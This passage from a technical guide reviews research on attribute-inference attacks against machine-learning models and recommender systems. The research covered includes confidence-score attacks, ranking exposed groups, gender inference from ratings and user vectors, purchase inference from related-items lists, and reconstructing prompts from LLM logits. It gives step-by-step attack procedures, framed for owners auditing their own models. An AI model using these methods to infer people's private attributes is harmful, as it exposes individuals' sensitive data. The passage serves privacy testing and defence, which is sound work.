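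The eight-of-ten result is less serious than it sounds, because Capano and Böhler counted any AUC above 0.5 as detectable and tried many set-ups for each task. They also chose conditions that encourage memorisation, fine-tuning on a single table with the same groupings of rows for up to 500 rounds. A signal appeared in 12% of runs when each training step required 50 predictions, but in only 1.8% when each step required 512. Under more realistic training, with several tables and random groupings, the signal remained in one task, and only after more rounds than developers normally use.

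This was a test of membership inference, so it doesn't show that an attacker could recover a missing attribute. It also leaves out the records in the context. An owner who hands these over with the model has published the table. If the owner keeps them on a server and returns only predictions, the black-box attacks from the previous section apply. Testing those attacks takes unusually little compute, because the owner can delete Ben's row from the context and run the attack again to see how much his record contributed, without retraining the model.

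## Finding out which attributes and which people are exposed

An attack's success rate can vary a lot between attributes and between groups of people, which a single rate for the whole model doesn't show. The attack on the warfarin model worked for only one of the two genes, and an attack on a single column of a table can work for some groups of people but not others. Several properties of the data and the model help explain these differences. An owner can measure most of them without running a full attack, which helps in deciding where to look first.

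### Number of values and base rate

In the steak survey, the attack inferred age correctly for 72 of the 75 people (96%) in case 1, where only one value gives the right label. When Mehnaz and colleagues tried to infer whether the same respondents drank alcohol, case 1 contained 49 people, and the attack was right about 48 of them (98%).

The tree revealed far more about age than about drinking, although the alcohol result looks slightly worse for privacy. Because 80% of the respondents drink, an attacker who guessed "yes" for the 49 would probably be right about 39 of them. Guessing 30–44, the most common age group in the survey, would be right for only 23 of the 75.

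The four attributes Jayaraman and Evans tested fit the same pattern. The last column gives the accuracy of their strongest black-box attack, which multiplies each value's imputed probability by the model's confidence.

| Attribute | Possible values | Always guessing the most common value | Imputation | Imputation and model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, Census19 | 2 | 52% | 59% | 64% |
| Gender, Texas-100X | 2 | 62% | 66% | 68% |
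| Ethnicity, Texas-100X | 2 | 72% | 72% | 74% |
| Race, Census19 | 7 | 78% | 82% | 83% |

The model added five points of accuracy for the most evenly split attribute and one point for the most lopsided. Four attributes are too few to establish a rule, and the pattern arises partly because accuracy has little room to improve when the same guess is already right for 78% of people. For lopsided attributes, the owner should look at PPV for the rare value instead of accuracy.

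The number of values an attribute can take also limits how much memorisation a test can show. Yeom and colleagues consider a model that fits its training records perfectly and is useless on everyone else. The attacker is always right about people in the training data and, if the attribute has m equally common values, right about one in m other people. Attribute advantage is the difference between these rates, 1 − 1/m, which is 50 percentage points for a yes/no attribute and 75 for one with four values.

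### Correlation with the label

A model learns how its inputs relate to the label, so an attribute closely tied to the label should be easier to infer. Kabir and colleagues tested this with a controlled experiment. In Census19, the sensitive attribute was marital status and the label was whether the person earned over $90,000. In Texas-100X, the sensitive attribute was the patient's sex and the label was whether the patient had one of the ten most common procedures.

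They built 19 training sets from each dataset, choosing records so that the correlation between the sensitive attribute and the label ranged from 0 to −0.9 in Census19 and from 0 to 0.9 in Texas-100X. In every set, the two labels were equally common, and so were the two values of the sensitive attribute. They then trained a neural network on each set and attacked the network.

The confidence-score and label-only attacks became steadily more successful as the correlation strengthened from −0.2 to −0.9 on Census19 and from 0.3 to 0.9 on Texas-100X. The sign doesn't matter, since it depends only on which value the researchers code as 1. Imputation did not improve in the same way, because the imputer had one set of outside records with the original data's correlation, and these matched the training data less and less well.

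A two-by-two table shows why correlation matters. Suppose two towns each have 200 respondents to the film survey. In each town, half the respondents are very happily married, and half said "yes" to the film question.

| | Less happy | Very happy |
|---|---|---|
| **North town, correlation 0.6:** "yes" | 80 | 20 |
| "no" | 20 | 80 |
| **South town, correlation 0.2:** "yes" | 60 | 40 |
| "no" | 40 | 60 |

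A model that used only the town and the film answer would put the chance of a less happy marriage in North town at 0.8 for people who answered "yes" and 0.2 for those who answered "no". The difference, 0.6, is the confidence gap. In South town, the chances are 0.6 and 0.4, so the gap is 0.2. Anyone who can query the model can measure both gaps without knowing anyone's film answer. An attacker who picks the film answer that gives the true label higher confidence guesses "yes" for less happy people and "no" for very happy people. These guesses are right for 160 of the 200 people in North town and 120 in South town.

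But the attacker could make the same guesses without the model, knowing only that less happy people tend to say "yes". In a balanced table like this one, a guess from the label alone is right for a share of people equal to

(1 + |correlation|) / 2

At a correlation of 0.9, this simple rule is right 95% of the time. One would therefore expect the curves in the experiment to rise even if the attacks extracted only the direction of the correlation from the networks.

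A later test by Kabir and colleagues supports this reading. They divided Census19 into 51 groups by state and gave them correlations from 0 to −0.50. If the groups were the same size, the average correlation strength would be 0.25 and the rule would be right for 62.5% of people. The confidence-score attack was right for 62.6% and the label-only attack for 61.2%.

The Adult data leads to the same conclusion without artificial sampling. In this data, the correlation between marriage and high income is 0.44, the same as the MCC of the confidence-score attack on the decision tree. MCC is itself a correlation, so the two figures agree when an attacker guesses marital status almost entirely from income.

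Correlation with the label is still a useful warning sign, and the owner can calculate it for every sensitive column before training. A high correlation means that anyone who knows a person's label already has a strong clue to the sensitive value. Publishing the model adds to the risk only if outsiders don't already know about the correlation, because they can then learn it from the model.

### Influence and feature importance

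Unlike correlation, which describes the data, influence describes how much the model's output depends on the attribute. *A Methodology for Formalizing Model-Inversion Attacks* (Wu, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2016) studied influence for models whose inputs and outputs are all yes/no. For these models, as Yeom and colleagues explain, influence is the probability that switching the attribute changes the output when every combination of the other inputs is equally likely.

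Suppose a model predicts a less happy marriage only for college-educated men who said "yes" to the film question. The film answer changes the prediction in one of the four combinations of sex and education, so its influence is 25%. In the invented survey, it changes the prediction for three of the ten people (Ben, Dev and Femi). The attacker learns nothing about the other seven by switching the answer. An attribute can therefore decide the prediction for a few people even when its average influence is modest.

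For models that predict a number, Yeom and colleagues measure influence by how much the prediction changes when the attribute changes. In the earlier dosing example, attribute advantage was close to zero when influence was very small or very large. It peaked at about 16 points, when the attribute changed the predicted dose by 2.7 mg.

Kabir and colleagues contrast this rise and fall with correlation, which they call a consistent factor. The two findings are about different quantities, since attribute advantage can fall while the attacker's success on people in the training data keeps rising. An owner checking who is exposed should treat high influence as a warning, even if a test for memorisation detects none.

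Many machine learning tools report feature importance, but Mehnaz and colleagues found that it explained little about which attributes were exposed. The film answer had an importance of 7.3% in their General Social Survey (GSS) tree and marital status had 9.6% in their Adult tree, yet the confidence-score attack worked far better on marital status.

This is probably because importance is a share of whatever the model has learned. The GSS tree had learned almost nothing, while the Adult tree was right for 86.1% of its training records, compared with 75.1% from always predicting a low income. The 7.3% share in the GSS tree therefore represents much less improvement in prediction than the 9.6% share in the Adult tree.

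Mehnaz and colleagues point instead to the base rates, since the sensitive value was much rarer in the GSS data. This may be part of the answer, because a rare value limits how strong a correlation can be. Even if everyone who said "yes" had been less than very happily married, the correlation in the GSS data would have been only 0.67. The actual correlation was probably far weaker, as none of the inputs helped the model much.

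Switching the attribute in every record, as described earlier, is a more direct test than feature importance.

### Proxies among the known attributes

Sometimes another column reveals the sensitive attribute. Mehnaz and colleagues removed the "relationship" column from the Adult data because values such as "husband" and "wife" reveal marital status. Jayaraman and Evans likewise dropped race from the Texas data when the attacker was trying to infer ethnicity, because the two were highly correlated.

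Removing a proxy makes an experiment more informative, but the owner of a real model may have to keep it. An attacker who knows the proxy can infer the sensitive attribute without the model, so imputation succeeds more often and access to the model helps less. The model may also rely on the proxy instead of the sensitive attribute. Once a decision tree has separated husbands and wives from everyone else, it gains almost nothing by also splitting on marital status. Switching "married" to "single" then leaves the prediction unchanged, and the attack fails. This is little reassurance, because an attacker who doesn't know the person's relationship can try to infer that column instead.

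Less obvious proxies are common. The GSS table includes a column on pornography laws, which probably helps predict whether someone has watched an X-rated film. To find such columns, the owner can try to predict the sensitive attribute from each known attribute alone, then from all of them together. For any column that predicts it well, the owner has to consider whether a realistic attacker would know that column's value. An employer knows someone's occupation and an insurer may know a diagnosis, but a stranger may know neither.

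### Attributes that change over time

At best, an attack recovers the value that was true when the data was collected. A person's genes stay the same for life, but people marry, divorce and change jobs, and the film question covers only the year before the interview.

Published success rates do not account for attributes that have changed since the data was collected, because researchers score each guess against the value in the dataset. Suppose an attack correctly guesses the marital status of 70% of people at the time of the survey, and 10% of people have since switched between married and single. If the changes are independent of whether the guess was right, the guesses are correct today for 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of people.

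The attacker's other information also goes out of date. Someone who earned $45,000 at the time of the survey may earn $60,000 now. If the attacker enters the current salary, the query won't match the person's record, and on the Adult models the guess would usually change from "single" to "married".

Some old answers can still do harm. Proof that someone cheated on a partner can do damage years later, and a patient can't change their genes after a leak. An owner who has surveyed the same people twice can score the attack's guesses against both sets of answers to see how quickly the risk fades.

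### Comparing groups of people

Researchers use the term disparate vulnerability when an attack succeeds more often on some groups than on others. In the most extreme example reported by Mehnaz and colleagues, the confidence-score attack on a decision tree trained on the Adult dataset identified 99.6% of married people who earned over $50,000, but only 1.4% of married people who earned less.

This seems to show that the model exposes married high earners almost completely. Splitting the guesses by income gives a different picture:

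| Income | Attacker's guess | Number of people | Guesses that were right | Share of the income band with that value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over $50,000 | married | 8,678 | 86.9% | 86.2% |
| Over $50,000 | single | 95 | 70.5% | 13.8% |
| $50,000 or less | married | 230 | 55.2% | 35.3% |
| $50,000 or less | single | 26,219 | 64.9% | 64.7% |

The attacker found nearly all the married high earners by guessing "married" for nearly all high earners, and those guesses were hardly more reliable than the base rate. The model made a real difference for the 325 people in the two middle rows, where the attacker departed from the obvious guess. When the attacker guessed that a high earner was single, the guess was right 70.5% of the time, five times the base rate for high earners. Imputation from age, occupation and the other columns might pick out some of the same people, so the owner would have to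 run it on these 325 before attributing their exposure to the model.

Differences between women and men need the same treatment. The label-only attack on the Adult neural network was right about 85.9% of women and 62.4% of men. Mehnaz and colleagues argue that random guessing would do about equally well on both groups, but an attacker can do better by guessing the more common marital status for each sex. In the main file of the public Adult data, about 17% of women are married. At that rate, around 2,000 of the 11,486 women in the training data were married, so about 14,900 of the 23,736 men were too.

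| | Label-only attack | Most common value for that sex |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 85.9% | about 83% ("single") |
| Men | 62.4% | about 63% ("married") |

The 23-point gap between the sexes almost disappears when the attack is compared with a constant guess, which it beat by about three points for women and not at all for men. Even those three points did not require the model, since the income rule made exactly as many right and wrong guesses. The attack also did better on Black respondents (78.2%) than on any other racial group, and its success varied by occupation. Those results need the same comparison before anyone can call them leakage.

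Mehnaz and colleagues looked for causes in the model's behaviour. The network predicted income more accurately for women (92.4%) than for men (81.4%), which fits the pattern, but they found no such consistent link across racial groups. Kabir and colleagues also found no relationship between the model's accuracy and the attack's success across their 51 state groups. They report that Dibbo, Chung and Mehnaz (2023) had examined several possible causes and found none that held consistently.

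They attribute the gap to correlation within each group. They made nine versions of the Census19 training data, strengthening the link between marriage and income among women while weakening it among men. Attack success rose for women and fell for men. This is good evidence that correlation can cause such gaps, although guessing from the label would again produce the same pattern. They later built a defence that evens out these correlations.

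### How an attacker can find the exposed groups

The owner can calculate correlations within groups because the owner has the sensitive column. An attacker doesn't, but Kabir and colleagues show how to estimate which groups have the strongest correlation from confidence scores alone. For marital status and income, the attacker does the following:

1. Query the model twice for each person, once as married and once as single.
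2. Keep the people whose income band the model gets right both times.
3. Plot each person as a point, with the confidence for "married" on one axis and the confidence for "single" on the other.
4. Within each group, fit one straight line to the high earners and another to the low earners.
5. Measure the angle between the two lines, called the angular difference, and rank the groups by it.

People for whom the model's confidence is very high lie near the corner where both scores are 1. Those for whom it is lower form two tails, which point in different directions because the model is more confident about high earners when they are entered as married and about low earners when they are entered as single.

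Suppose a typical high earner in one state scores 0.9 as married and 0.8 as single, and a typical low earner scores the reverse. Lines to these two points from the corner where both scores equal 1 are about 37 degrees apart. If the scores were 0.9 and 0.88, the lines would be only 10 degrees apart. Averaging the confidence gaps works less well because so many scores lie between 0.95 and 1 that they obscure the differences.

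On Census19, the ranking by angular difference was close to the true ranking by attack success. The rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for a reversed order, was 0.88 for the confidence-score attack and 0.91 for the label-only attack. On Texas-100X, the correlations were −0.93 and −0.92. An attacker who trusted the Texas ranking would start with the least exposed patients, although Kabir and colleagues count this result as a success too. The order probably flipped because they had given the Texas groups positive correlations and the Census19 groups negative ones. An attacker therefore also needs to know whether the correlation is positive or negative, but may be able to infer this from the model's outputs.

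The researchers compared the method with an attacker who ranks groups using a large set of outside records. This attacker did little better than chance, but the comparison was unfair because the outside records could not contain the differences that the researchers had built into the training data.

### What targeting gains

After ranking the groups, the attacker can attack only those at the top. The simpler version uses one attribute, such as state or occupation. The nested version combines several, for example by selecting people in both an exposed occupation and an exposed racial group. The imputation results in the table below are also for selected targets, chosen by imputation's success on well-matched outside records.

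| Share of guesses that were right | Everyone | Top 10%, one attribute | Top 10%, several attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census19, confidence-score | 62.6% | 72.5% | 69.4% |
| Census19, label-only | 61.2% | 72.9% | 70.3% |
| Census19, ideal imputation | 65.4% | 67.3% | 66.9% |
| Texas-100X, confidence-score | 61.0% | 62.8% | 66.1% |
| Texas-100X, label-only | 61.5% | 69.7% | 64.9% |
| Texas-100X, ideal imputation | 59.3% | 66.8% | 72.0% |
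| Adult, confidence-score | 70.0% | 81.6% | 86.7% |
| Adult, label-only | 70.6% | 81.7% | 86.8% |
| Adult, ideal imputation | 74.5% | 81.5% | 77.9% |

Targeting the top 5% of Census19 raised the confidence-score attack by 10.7 percentage points, to 73.3%. Kabir and colleagues describe this as a 17% gain, measured relative to the original score. Networks with two, three and four hidden layers gave similar results.

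In the most exposed Census19 states, the correlation was close to −0.5, so guessing from income alone would be right about 75% of the time, slightly more often than the attack was. The attacker's gain from the model was knowing which states to choose, which could be valuable in a real release.

The Adult results matter more because nobody adjusted the data. With one attribute, ideal imputation matched the attacks. With four (occupation, type of employer, race and sex), the attacks were almost nine points ahead. This is the best evidence that targeting can extract something from a model that outside data would not provide. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had also reported how many people in the selected tenth were married, because if the selection consisted of women, for instance, always guessing "single" could be right for about 83% of them.

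The highest accuracy was 100%, on the top 1% of Texas-100X after selection by five attributes. The ten patient groups had at most 1,000 records each, so the top 1% was at most about 100 people. Accuracy fell to between 66% and 68% on the top 5%. The sensitive attribute was sex, and one of the five selecting attributes was the admitting diagnosis, so the final group may have consisted of patients with a condition that affects only one sex. In that case, the diagnosis would reveal the patient's sex, and the attacker could have made the same guesses without the model.

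### Checking groups and individuals

The owner can score the attack and the imputer directly on every group, then rank the groups by how much the attack outperforms the imputer. Small groups can look exposed by chance. If an attack is 70% accurate for everyone and the owner tests it on 50 groups of 100 people, its accuracy on the highest-scoring group will still be about 10 points above average. The owner can check for this by picking out the groups that look most exposed on one half of the records and measuring them again on the other half.

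Groups also overlap. In an example from Kabir and colleagues, a model exposes nurses more than people in other jobs, which makes women look more exposed than men, since more women are nurses. The paper compares this with a study of admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, where women were rejected more often overall because they applied to more competitive departments, but often did better than men within individual departments. If the gap between women and men disappears within each occupation, the owner should concentrate on occupation.

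Some exposed people don't belong to any obvious group. Jayaraman and Evans removed from the training data about 39 Hispanic patients whom their white-box attack had found and imputation had missed. After they retrained the model, about 23 of these patients were still exposed, and about 11 other patients were exposed for the first time. A list of exposed people from one trained model is therefore incomplete. Training the model several times and combining the lists would find more of them.

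## Testing a recommender system

A recommender system suggests films, books or products by learning from what its users have watched, bought or rated. To test one for attribute inference, its owner has to adapt the methods used on tabular data, because a recommender's data often has no column for the fact an attacker wants.

### Ratings instead of columns

The data is a matrix with a row for each user and a column for each item. Most cells are empty, because people try only a small part of any catalogue. MovieLens 1M, a public set of film ratings used in most of the studies below, has about a million ratings by 6,040 users, which fill about 5% of its cells.

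Many recommenders predict the missing ratings by matrix factorisation. This gives each user and each item a short list of numbers, called a vector. To predict a rating, the system multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds up the results. Training adjusts the vectors until the predictions come close to the known ratings. Suppose three people from the invented survey also use a film service:

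| | Film P (2, 0) | Film Q (0, 2) | Film R (0.5, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (2, 1) | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Ben (1, 2) | 2 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Dev (1, 2) | 2 | 4 | not rated |

Dev's predicted rating for film R is 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 2 = 4.5, so the service recommends it to him. Real systems use longer vectors, often with dozens of numbers.

Nobody told this service that Ana is a woman and that Ben and Dev are men, but Ana's vector differs from theirs. If most women on the service have vectors like Ana's and most men have vectors like Ben's, anyone who sees a vector can guess the user's gender. The black-box attacks on tables won't work here, because the model has no gender input for the attacker to change. Instead, the attacker trains a second model to guess gender from the vectors of users who have disclosed it, then applies that model to everyone else.

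The secret can also be a cell of the matrix, such as whether Dev bought a particular book, and inferring it requires a different kind of attack.

### Profiling and inversion

Researchers describe many attacks on recommenders as attribute inference, but some of them don't involve the recommender. It helps to sort attackers by what they can see.

| The attacker sees | Typical attack | Does it invert a model? |
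|---|---|---|
| The user's ratings | Learn how ratings differ between, say, women and men | No. This is ordinary profiling from behaviour, and would work if the recommender did not exist. |
| The recommendations shown to the user | Do the same with lists of recommended items | Yes, if the attacker can't see the ratings. The list is the model's output and carries traces of them. |
| The user's vector | Do the same with vectors | Yes. The vector is part of the model, and training fitted it to this user's ratings. |
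| The whole model | Also multiply the vectors to estimate the user's ratings | Yes. |

*Towards Purpose-Aware Privacy-Preserving Techniques for Predictive Applications* (Slokom, 2024) similarly distinguishes attacks on a system's input data from attacks on its output.

Guessing a value from someone's ratings is a baseline for recommender systems, as imputation is for tables. An attacker who already has Dev's ratings gains little from his vector or recommendations, since the system computed both from those ratings and other people's. For an attacker without the ratings, the baseline is guessing the most common value, and any accuracy above that comes from the recommender. The owner therefore has to decide which attacker to test before interpreting a score.

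The whole model can reveal more than an attribute. Multiplying Dev's vector by those of films P and Q gives 2 and 4, exactly the ratings he submitted. But the same calculation gives 4.5 for film R, which he never rated, so the attacker can't tell real ratings from predictions without further evidence. (Membership inference, which He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender System*, survey, tries to settle that question.)

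The comparison with people outside the training data must also change, because matrix factorisation doesn't produce user vectors for them. The owner can hold back some users, train on the rest, and then fit a vector to each held-back user's ratings while keeping the item vectors fixed.

### Guessing gender from ratings

*BlurMe* (Weinsberg, Bhagat and Ioannidis, 2012) showed that a recommender can infer users' gender from their ratings alone, after learning from a relatively small number of users who had disclosed it. The paper also presented a defence, covered in a later section. Strucks, Slokom and Larson (2019) reproduced the study and reported 80.2% accuracy for the attack using logistic regression, which classifies users by a weighted sum of their ratings. About 71% of MovieLens users are men, so the attack makes just under a third fewer mistakes than always guessing "man".

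A recommender can speed up the process by choosing which items to ask about. New users expect to rate a few films so that the service can learn their taste. Bhagat, Weinsberg and colleagues (2013), in *Recommending with an Agenda*, designed a service that picks those films to reveal a hidden attribute. They added a term to matrix factorisation for how each group rates each film:

rating = (user vector · film vector) + group's bias for the film + noise

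Suppose the model expects women to give film S a 4 and men a 3, and expects a 3 for film T from women and a 3.4 from men. A new user rates S at 4.5 and T at 3. For each film, the service takes half the gap between the groups and multiplies it by the distance of the rating from the midpoint:

0.5 × (4.5 − 3.5) + (−0.2) × (3 − 3.2) = 0.54

The total is positive, so the attacker guesses that the user is a woman. Almost all of the total comes from Film S, because women and men differ more in how they rate it. The full rule is sign(δᵀMr̄), where δ contains the half-gaps and r̄ contains the distances from the midpoints. The matrix M discounts what the user's general taste could explain. Without M, the rule reduces to the simple sum above.

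Bhagat and colleagues tried two ways of choosing which films to ask a user to rate. The first uses the films with the largest gaps, in a fixed order. The second selects each film based on the user's previous answers. For every film not yet rated, it calculates the probability that the guess about gender would be wrong after the user rated that film, averaged over the ratings the user might give. It selects the film with the lowest average probability of error, and stops once confidence in the guess is high enough.

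With 20 ratings per user, the adaptive method came reasonably close to methods that used each user's full history. The fixed order did about as well for gender on MovieLens and for political views in a survey about television shows, so the attack doesn't need a complex method. Recommendations based on the chosen questions were nearly as accurate as those based on random ones, so users would not notice the attack through poor suggestions. But the tests replayed old ratings and could ask only about films each user had rated, while a real user may not have seen the most revealing ones.

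The full histories show how much information there is to find. The scores below are AUCs for telling the two groups apart, so a constant guess scores 0.5.

| Attribute | Most common value | AUC, Bhagat and colleagues' rule | AUC, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, MovieLens (18–35 or 36–65) | 57% older | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Gender, MovieLens | 71% men | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Gender, Flixster film ratings | 63% women | 0.65 | 0.86 |
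| Politics, television shows | 62% Democrats | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Gender, television shows | 64% women | 0.68 | 0.76 |

The difference on Flixster is probably due to the data each method uses. Bhagat and colleagues' rule uses only the ratings people gave, while their logistic regression recorded every unrated film as a zero, so it could also learn from which films people had chosen to watch. If this explanation is right, an owner who deletes the star ratings but keeps the viewing history removes little of the risk.

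All of this is profiling. The attacker in Bhagat and colleagues' scenario is the service itself, so withholding the model from outsiders would not help the service's users.

### Guessing from the list of recommendations

People share their lists of recommendations on social media, and anyone looking over a user's shoulder can read them. *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) tests what such a list reveals about someone whose ratings the attacker can't see. Zhang and Liu trained the recommender LightGCN on MovieLens and took its top 20 films for each user.

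The simplest attacker trains a classifier directly on the film numbers in these lists, using people who have disclosed the attribute. A stronger attacker also knows the film titles and some other users' viewing histories, and proceeds as follows:

1. Run several standard recommenders on the known histories, and keep the one whose lists overlap most with the real service's. Plain matrix factorisation reproduced about 62% of LightGCN's top 20.
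2. Use this substitute, together with a language model's representation of the titles, to find films similar to those on the target's list. Extend the list from 20 films to 50.
3. Combine the films' vectors, with weights learned from the data, and train a classifier on the result.

The table shows the best accuracy at each level of access. The baselines come from the public MovieLens file, in which the most common age group is 25–34 and the most common occupation is student.

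| Attribute | Most common value | List only | List and titles | List, titles and other users' histories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 71% | 71.0% | 73.9% | 76.4% |
| Age, 7 groups | 35% | 35.0% | 41.2% | 46.5% |
| Occupation, 21 groups | 13% | 12.8% | 16.7% | 21.4% |

Zhang and Liu conclude that recommendation lists can expose personal profiles. The evidence is weak for an attacker who has only the list, because this attacker's accuracy for all three attributes was about the same as always guessing the most common value. The list may still hold some information, since this attacker had an F1 of 0.64 for gender, and a constant guess would score only 0.42 if that F1 is an average over women and men.

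The stronger attacker clearly learned something, but some of the improvement may be due to a better classifier rather than the extra data, since the attackers in the different columns did not all use the same classifier. The attack works even when few users have disclosed their gender. When the share who had done so rose from 10% to 90%, the best-informed attacker's accuracy rose only from 76.1% to 76.4%.

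Any comparison with the 80.2% from ratings is rough, because the studies divided the data differently. But it suggests that a well-equipped attacker with a list of 20 films can improve on the constant guess of gender by more than half as much as an attacker with the ratings.

*Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2026) also uses film lists to infer users' gender, birth year and occupation. It represents users, films and attributes as a network of linked facts, and leaves the comparison with ordinary classifiers to later work.

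Some recommenders take facts such as age and gender as extra inputs. Slokom found that these systems leak personal information into their recommendation lists, but so do systems that use only behaviour. The extra inputs made recommendations slightly more accurate, though not equally for all users, and less varied. An owner can therefore drop these inputs with little loss of accuracy, but still has to test the lists for leaks.

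### Guessing from user vectors

Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, tested whether user vectors reveal users' attributes. An owner who passes these vectors to another department or company may regard them as meaningless numbers. The researchers trained a small neural network on the vectors and attributes of 80% of users, then used it to guess the attributes of the other 20%. On each dataset, they attacked three kinds of recommender, none of which had received the attributes as inputs.

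The scores are balanced accuracy, which is the same as the weighted accuracy described earlier.

| Dataset | Gender (constant guess 50%) | Age, 3 groups (constant guess 33%) |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M, films | 70–75% | 57–62% |
| Last.fm-360K, music | 71–73% | 54–58% |
| LFM-2B, music | 62–68% | 33–34% |

The attack works even with a simple classifier. In a further test on gender in MovieLens, a single-layer network scored 75%, and adding layers did not help. The information can be extracted from the vectors with little processing, as in the example of Ana, Ben and Dev.

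Feng and colleagues did not measure how well the same attacker would do with the users' ratings. Their scores therefore show what an attacker without the ratings would gain from the vectors, but not whether the vectors would help an attacker who already has the ratings.

### Why some attributes are easier to infer

Raw accuracy exaggerates how much more exposed gender is than occupation, because gender has two values in these datasets and occupation has 21. A fairer measure is the share of the constant guess's mistakes that an attack avoids. In Zhang and Liu's strongest attack, this was a little under a fifth for both gender and age, and about a tenth for occupation. Results also depend on how researchers divide an attribute. When Bhagat and colleagues split age into two groups, they could infer it better than gender.

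An attribute is easiest to infer when the groups disagree strongly about particular items. Bhagat and colleagues found the largest gaps between women and men on MovieLens and the smallest in the television survey, where gender was also harder to infer. Occupation is harder to infer, probably because many of the 21 groups are small and few films appeal to one job in particular. The system's owner can calculate these gaps before running any attack, as long as some users have disclosed the attribute.

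The amount of data may also help explain why the attack on age failed on LFM-2B. That dataset has only about 28 listening records per item, compared with about 545 in Last.fm-360K, so its recommender had much less data for learning each item's vector. But this doesn't explain everything, because the attack on gender still did well above chance using the same vectors.

MovieLens also records postcodes, but none of these studies reports how well an attacker could infer where someone lives.

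### Inferring purchases from public lists

The attacks described so far rely on general links between taste and an attribute. *You Might Also Like* (Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues, 2011) showed that public recommendations can also reveal what a particular person has just bought. Many shops show, next to each item, a list of what else its buyers bought. These lists combine the purchases of thousands or millions of people without naming anyone, but they change whenever someone buys something.

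Suppose Ben has publicly reviewed five little-known books. The attacker wants to know what else he buys, and does the following:

1. Save the related-items lists for the five books every day.
2. Compare each day's lists with the previous ones, noting which books have appeared or moved up.
3. For every other book, count how many of the five lists it rose in, giving more weight to lists that belong to obscure books.
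4. If the count passes a threshold, conclude that Ben acquired that book during this period.

The attack works because a purchase links the new book to everything else the buyer owns. Cosine similarity, a common measure, is the number of people who own both books divided by the square root of the product of the two books' owner counts. If 40 people own one of Ben's books, 25 own a new one and 3 own both, the similarity is 3/√(40 × 25) = 0.095. When Ben buys the new book, the similarity becomes 4/√(40 × 26) = 0.124, which may be enough to move the new book up the list. Anyone could have caused a single rise, but five rises on the same day, in the lists of five unrelated books, suggest a buyer who owns all five.

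Popular books are much less useful. If 40,000 people own Ben's book and 10 of them also own the new one, his purchase raises the similarity only from 0.0100 to 0.0108.

Calandrino and colleagues tried versions of the attack on four websites and on a simulated service:

| System | What the attacker knew | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hunch, a personalisation site | 15 answers from each of 5 volunteers | A third of the hidden answers, with no errors |
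| LibraryThing, a book catalogue | 200 books for each of 3 very active users | 58 guesses per user at 50% accuracy, or 6 at 90% |
| Last.fm, a music service | 500 tracks for each of 9 users | For one user, 557 correct guesses at 21% accuracy, or 7 at 70% |
| Amazon | Public reviews by several hundred active customers | A few guesses that later reviews supported |
| Simulation with Netflix ratings | Half the history of about 1,570 users | 4.5% of a month's ratings at 90% accuracy |

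Last.fm updated its lists only once during the experiment, after four months, which weakened the attack because other users' listening obscured the effects of any one user's. On Amazon, most guesses could not be checked. In one case that could be, a film entered the lists of five items a customer had reviewed, its sales rank jumped at about the same time, and the customer reviewed the film within a month.

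These scores need a different baseline from the earlier ones because there is no single most common value to guess. Calandrino and colleagues compared their attack on Hunch with a predictor that used the same published statistics to guess each answer from the known ones. The attack was right 73.75% of the time and the predictor 33.75%. The comparison favours the attack because the researchers drew the simulated users' answers at random, separately for each question, so the known answers did not help predict the hidden ones. Real people's answers are more predictable. But the random answers also make the result unusually clear evidence that information about individuals leaked, because the attack could not have inferred the answers from a general pattern.

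The Netflix simulation supports the same conclusion. The typical film that the attack identified would have ranked below the user's top 1,000 in an ordinary recommender. Calandrino and colleagues note that the attack works better when nobody in the data resembles the target, and fails if the target is not in the data. Population inference works better when other people in the data do resemble the target, and it can work even if the target is not in the data.

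The simulation used a random sample of 10,000 Netflix users. The researchers expected accurate guesses to be difficult with all 460,000 users, because so many people rate the same pairs of films on the same day. The owner of a recommender system should therefore look first at items with few buyers and lists that update often. A system that matches items only by their descriptions is not exposed to this attack, because it doesn't use other customers' purchases.

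Some services instead find the users most similar to each customer and recommend what those users bought. An attacker who knows about eight of Ben's purchases can create fake accounts with the same eight items. Each fake account's nearest neighbours are then likely to be the other fakes and Ben. If so, any new item the service recommends to the fakes must come from Ben's history, because the fakes have bought nothing else.

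### Recommenders built on language models

Some newer recommenders describe the user to a large language model in words. A user types "Recommend me a movie", and the service expands this into a prompt that may include the user's age, gender and films they liked or disliked. The model outputs a score, called a logit, for every word or word fragment that could come next. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked in *Privacy Risks of LLM-Empowered Recommender Systems* whether someone who intercepts the logits on their way back to the service can reconstruct the prompt.

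Their attacker can send the model invented prompts and see the logits, but doesn't know its weights or the service's exact wording. The attack has four steps:

1. Build 1.5 million artificial prompts from public rating data, using many different templates.
2. Send them to the target model and collect the logits. Train a second language model to turn logits back into prompts.
3. Give this second model the intercepted logits and have it produce five candidate prompts.
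4. Send the candidates to the target model, and keep the one whose logits are closest to the intercepted ones. Repeat until the match stops improving, usually within two rounds.

Wang and colleagues attacked two designs, TallRec and CoLLM, in versions for films and for books. They measured the share of titles recovered and the share of prompts for which the attacker got both age and gender exactly right.

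| | Titles recovered | Age and gender both right |
|---|---|---|
| TallRec, films | 65% | 87% |
| TallRec, books | 35% | 83% |
| CoLLM, films | 51% | 50% |
| CoLLM, books | 26% | 28% |

The book data contained no ages or genders, so the researchers invented them for the prompts. They drew ages at random from 18 to 65, so a random guess would get both age and gender right about 1% of the time. The attacker could not have worked out these details from the books, which makes this a clear case of inversion rather than profiling. For films, MovieLens sorts people into age bands, and an attacker who always guessed the same band and gender would be right for at most about 35% of people. The baseline for titles is less certain. An inversion model trained on general instructions recovered almost no titles, but Wang and colleagues did not test an attacker who lists popular films.

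Films were easier to recover than books partly because about 96% of the film titles in the test also appeared in the attacker's artificial prompts, compared with 83% of the book titles. Book titles were also nearly twice as long on average, and the attack almost never recovered the longest ones. Longer prompts protected users somewhat, as scores fell by 20% to 24% when the number of titles rose from three to eleven.

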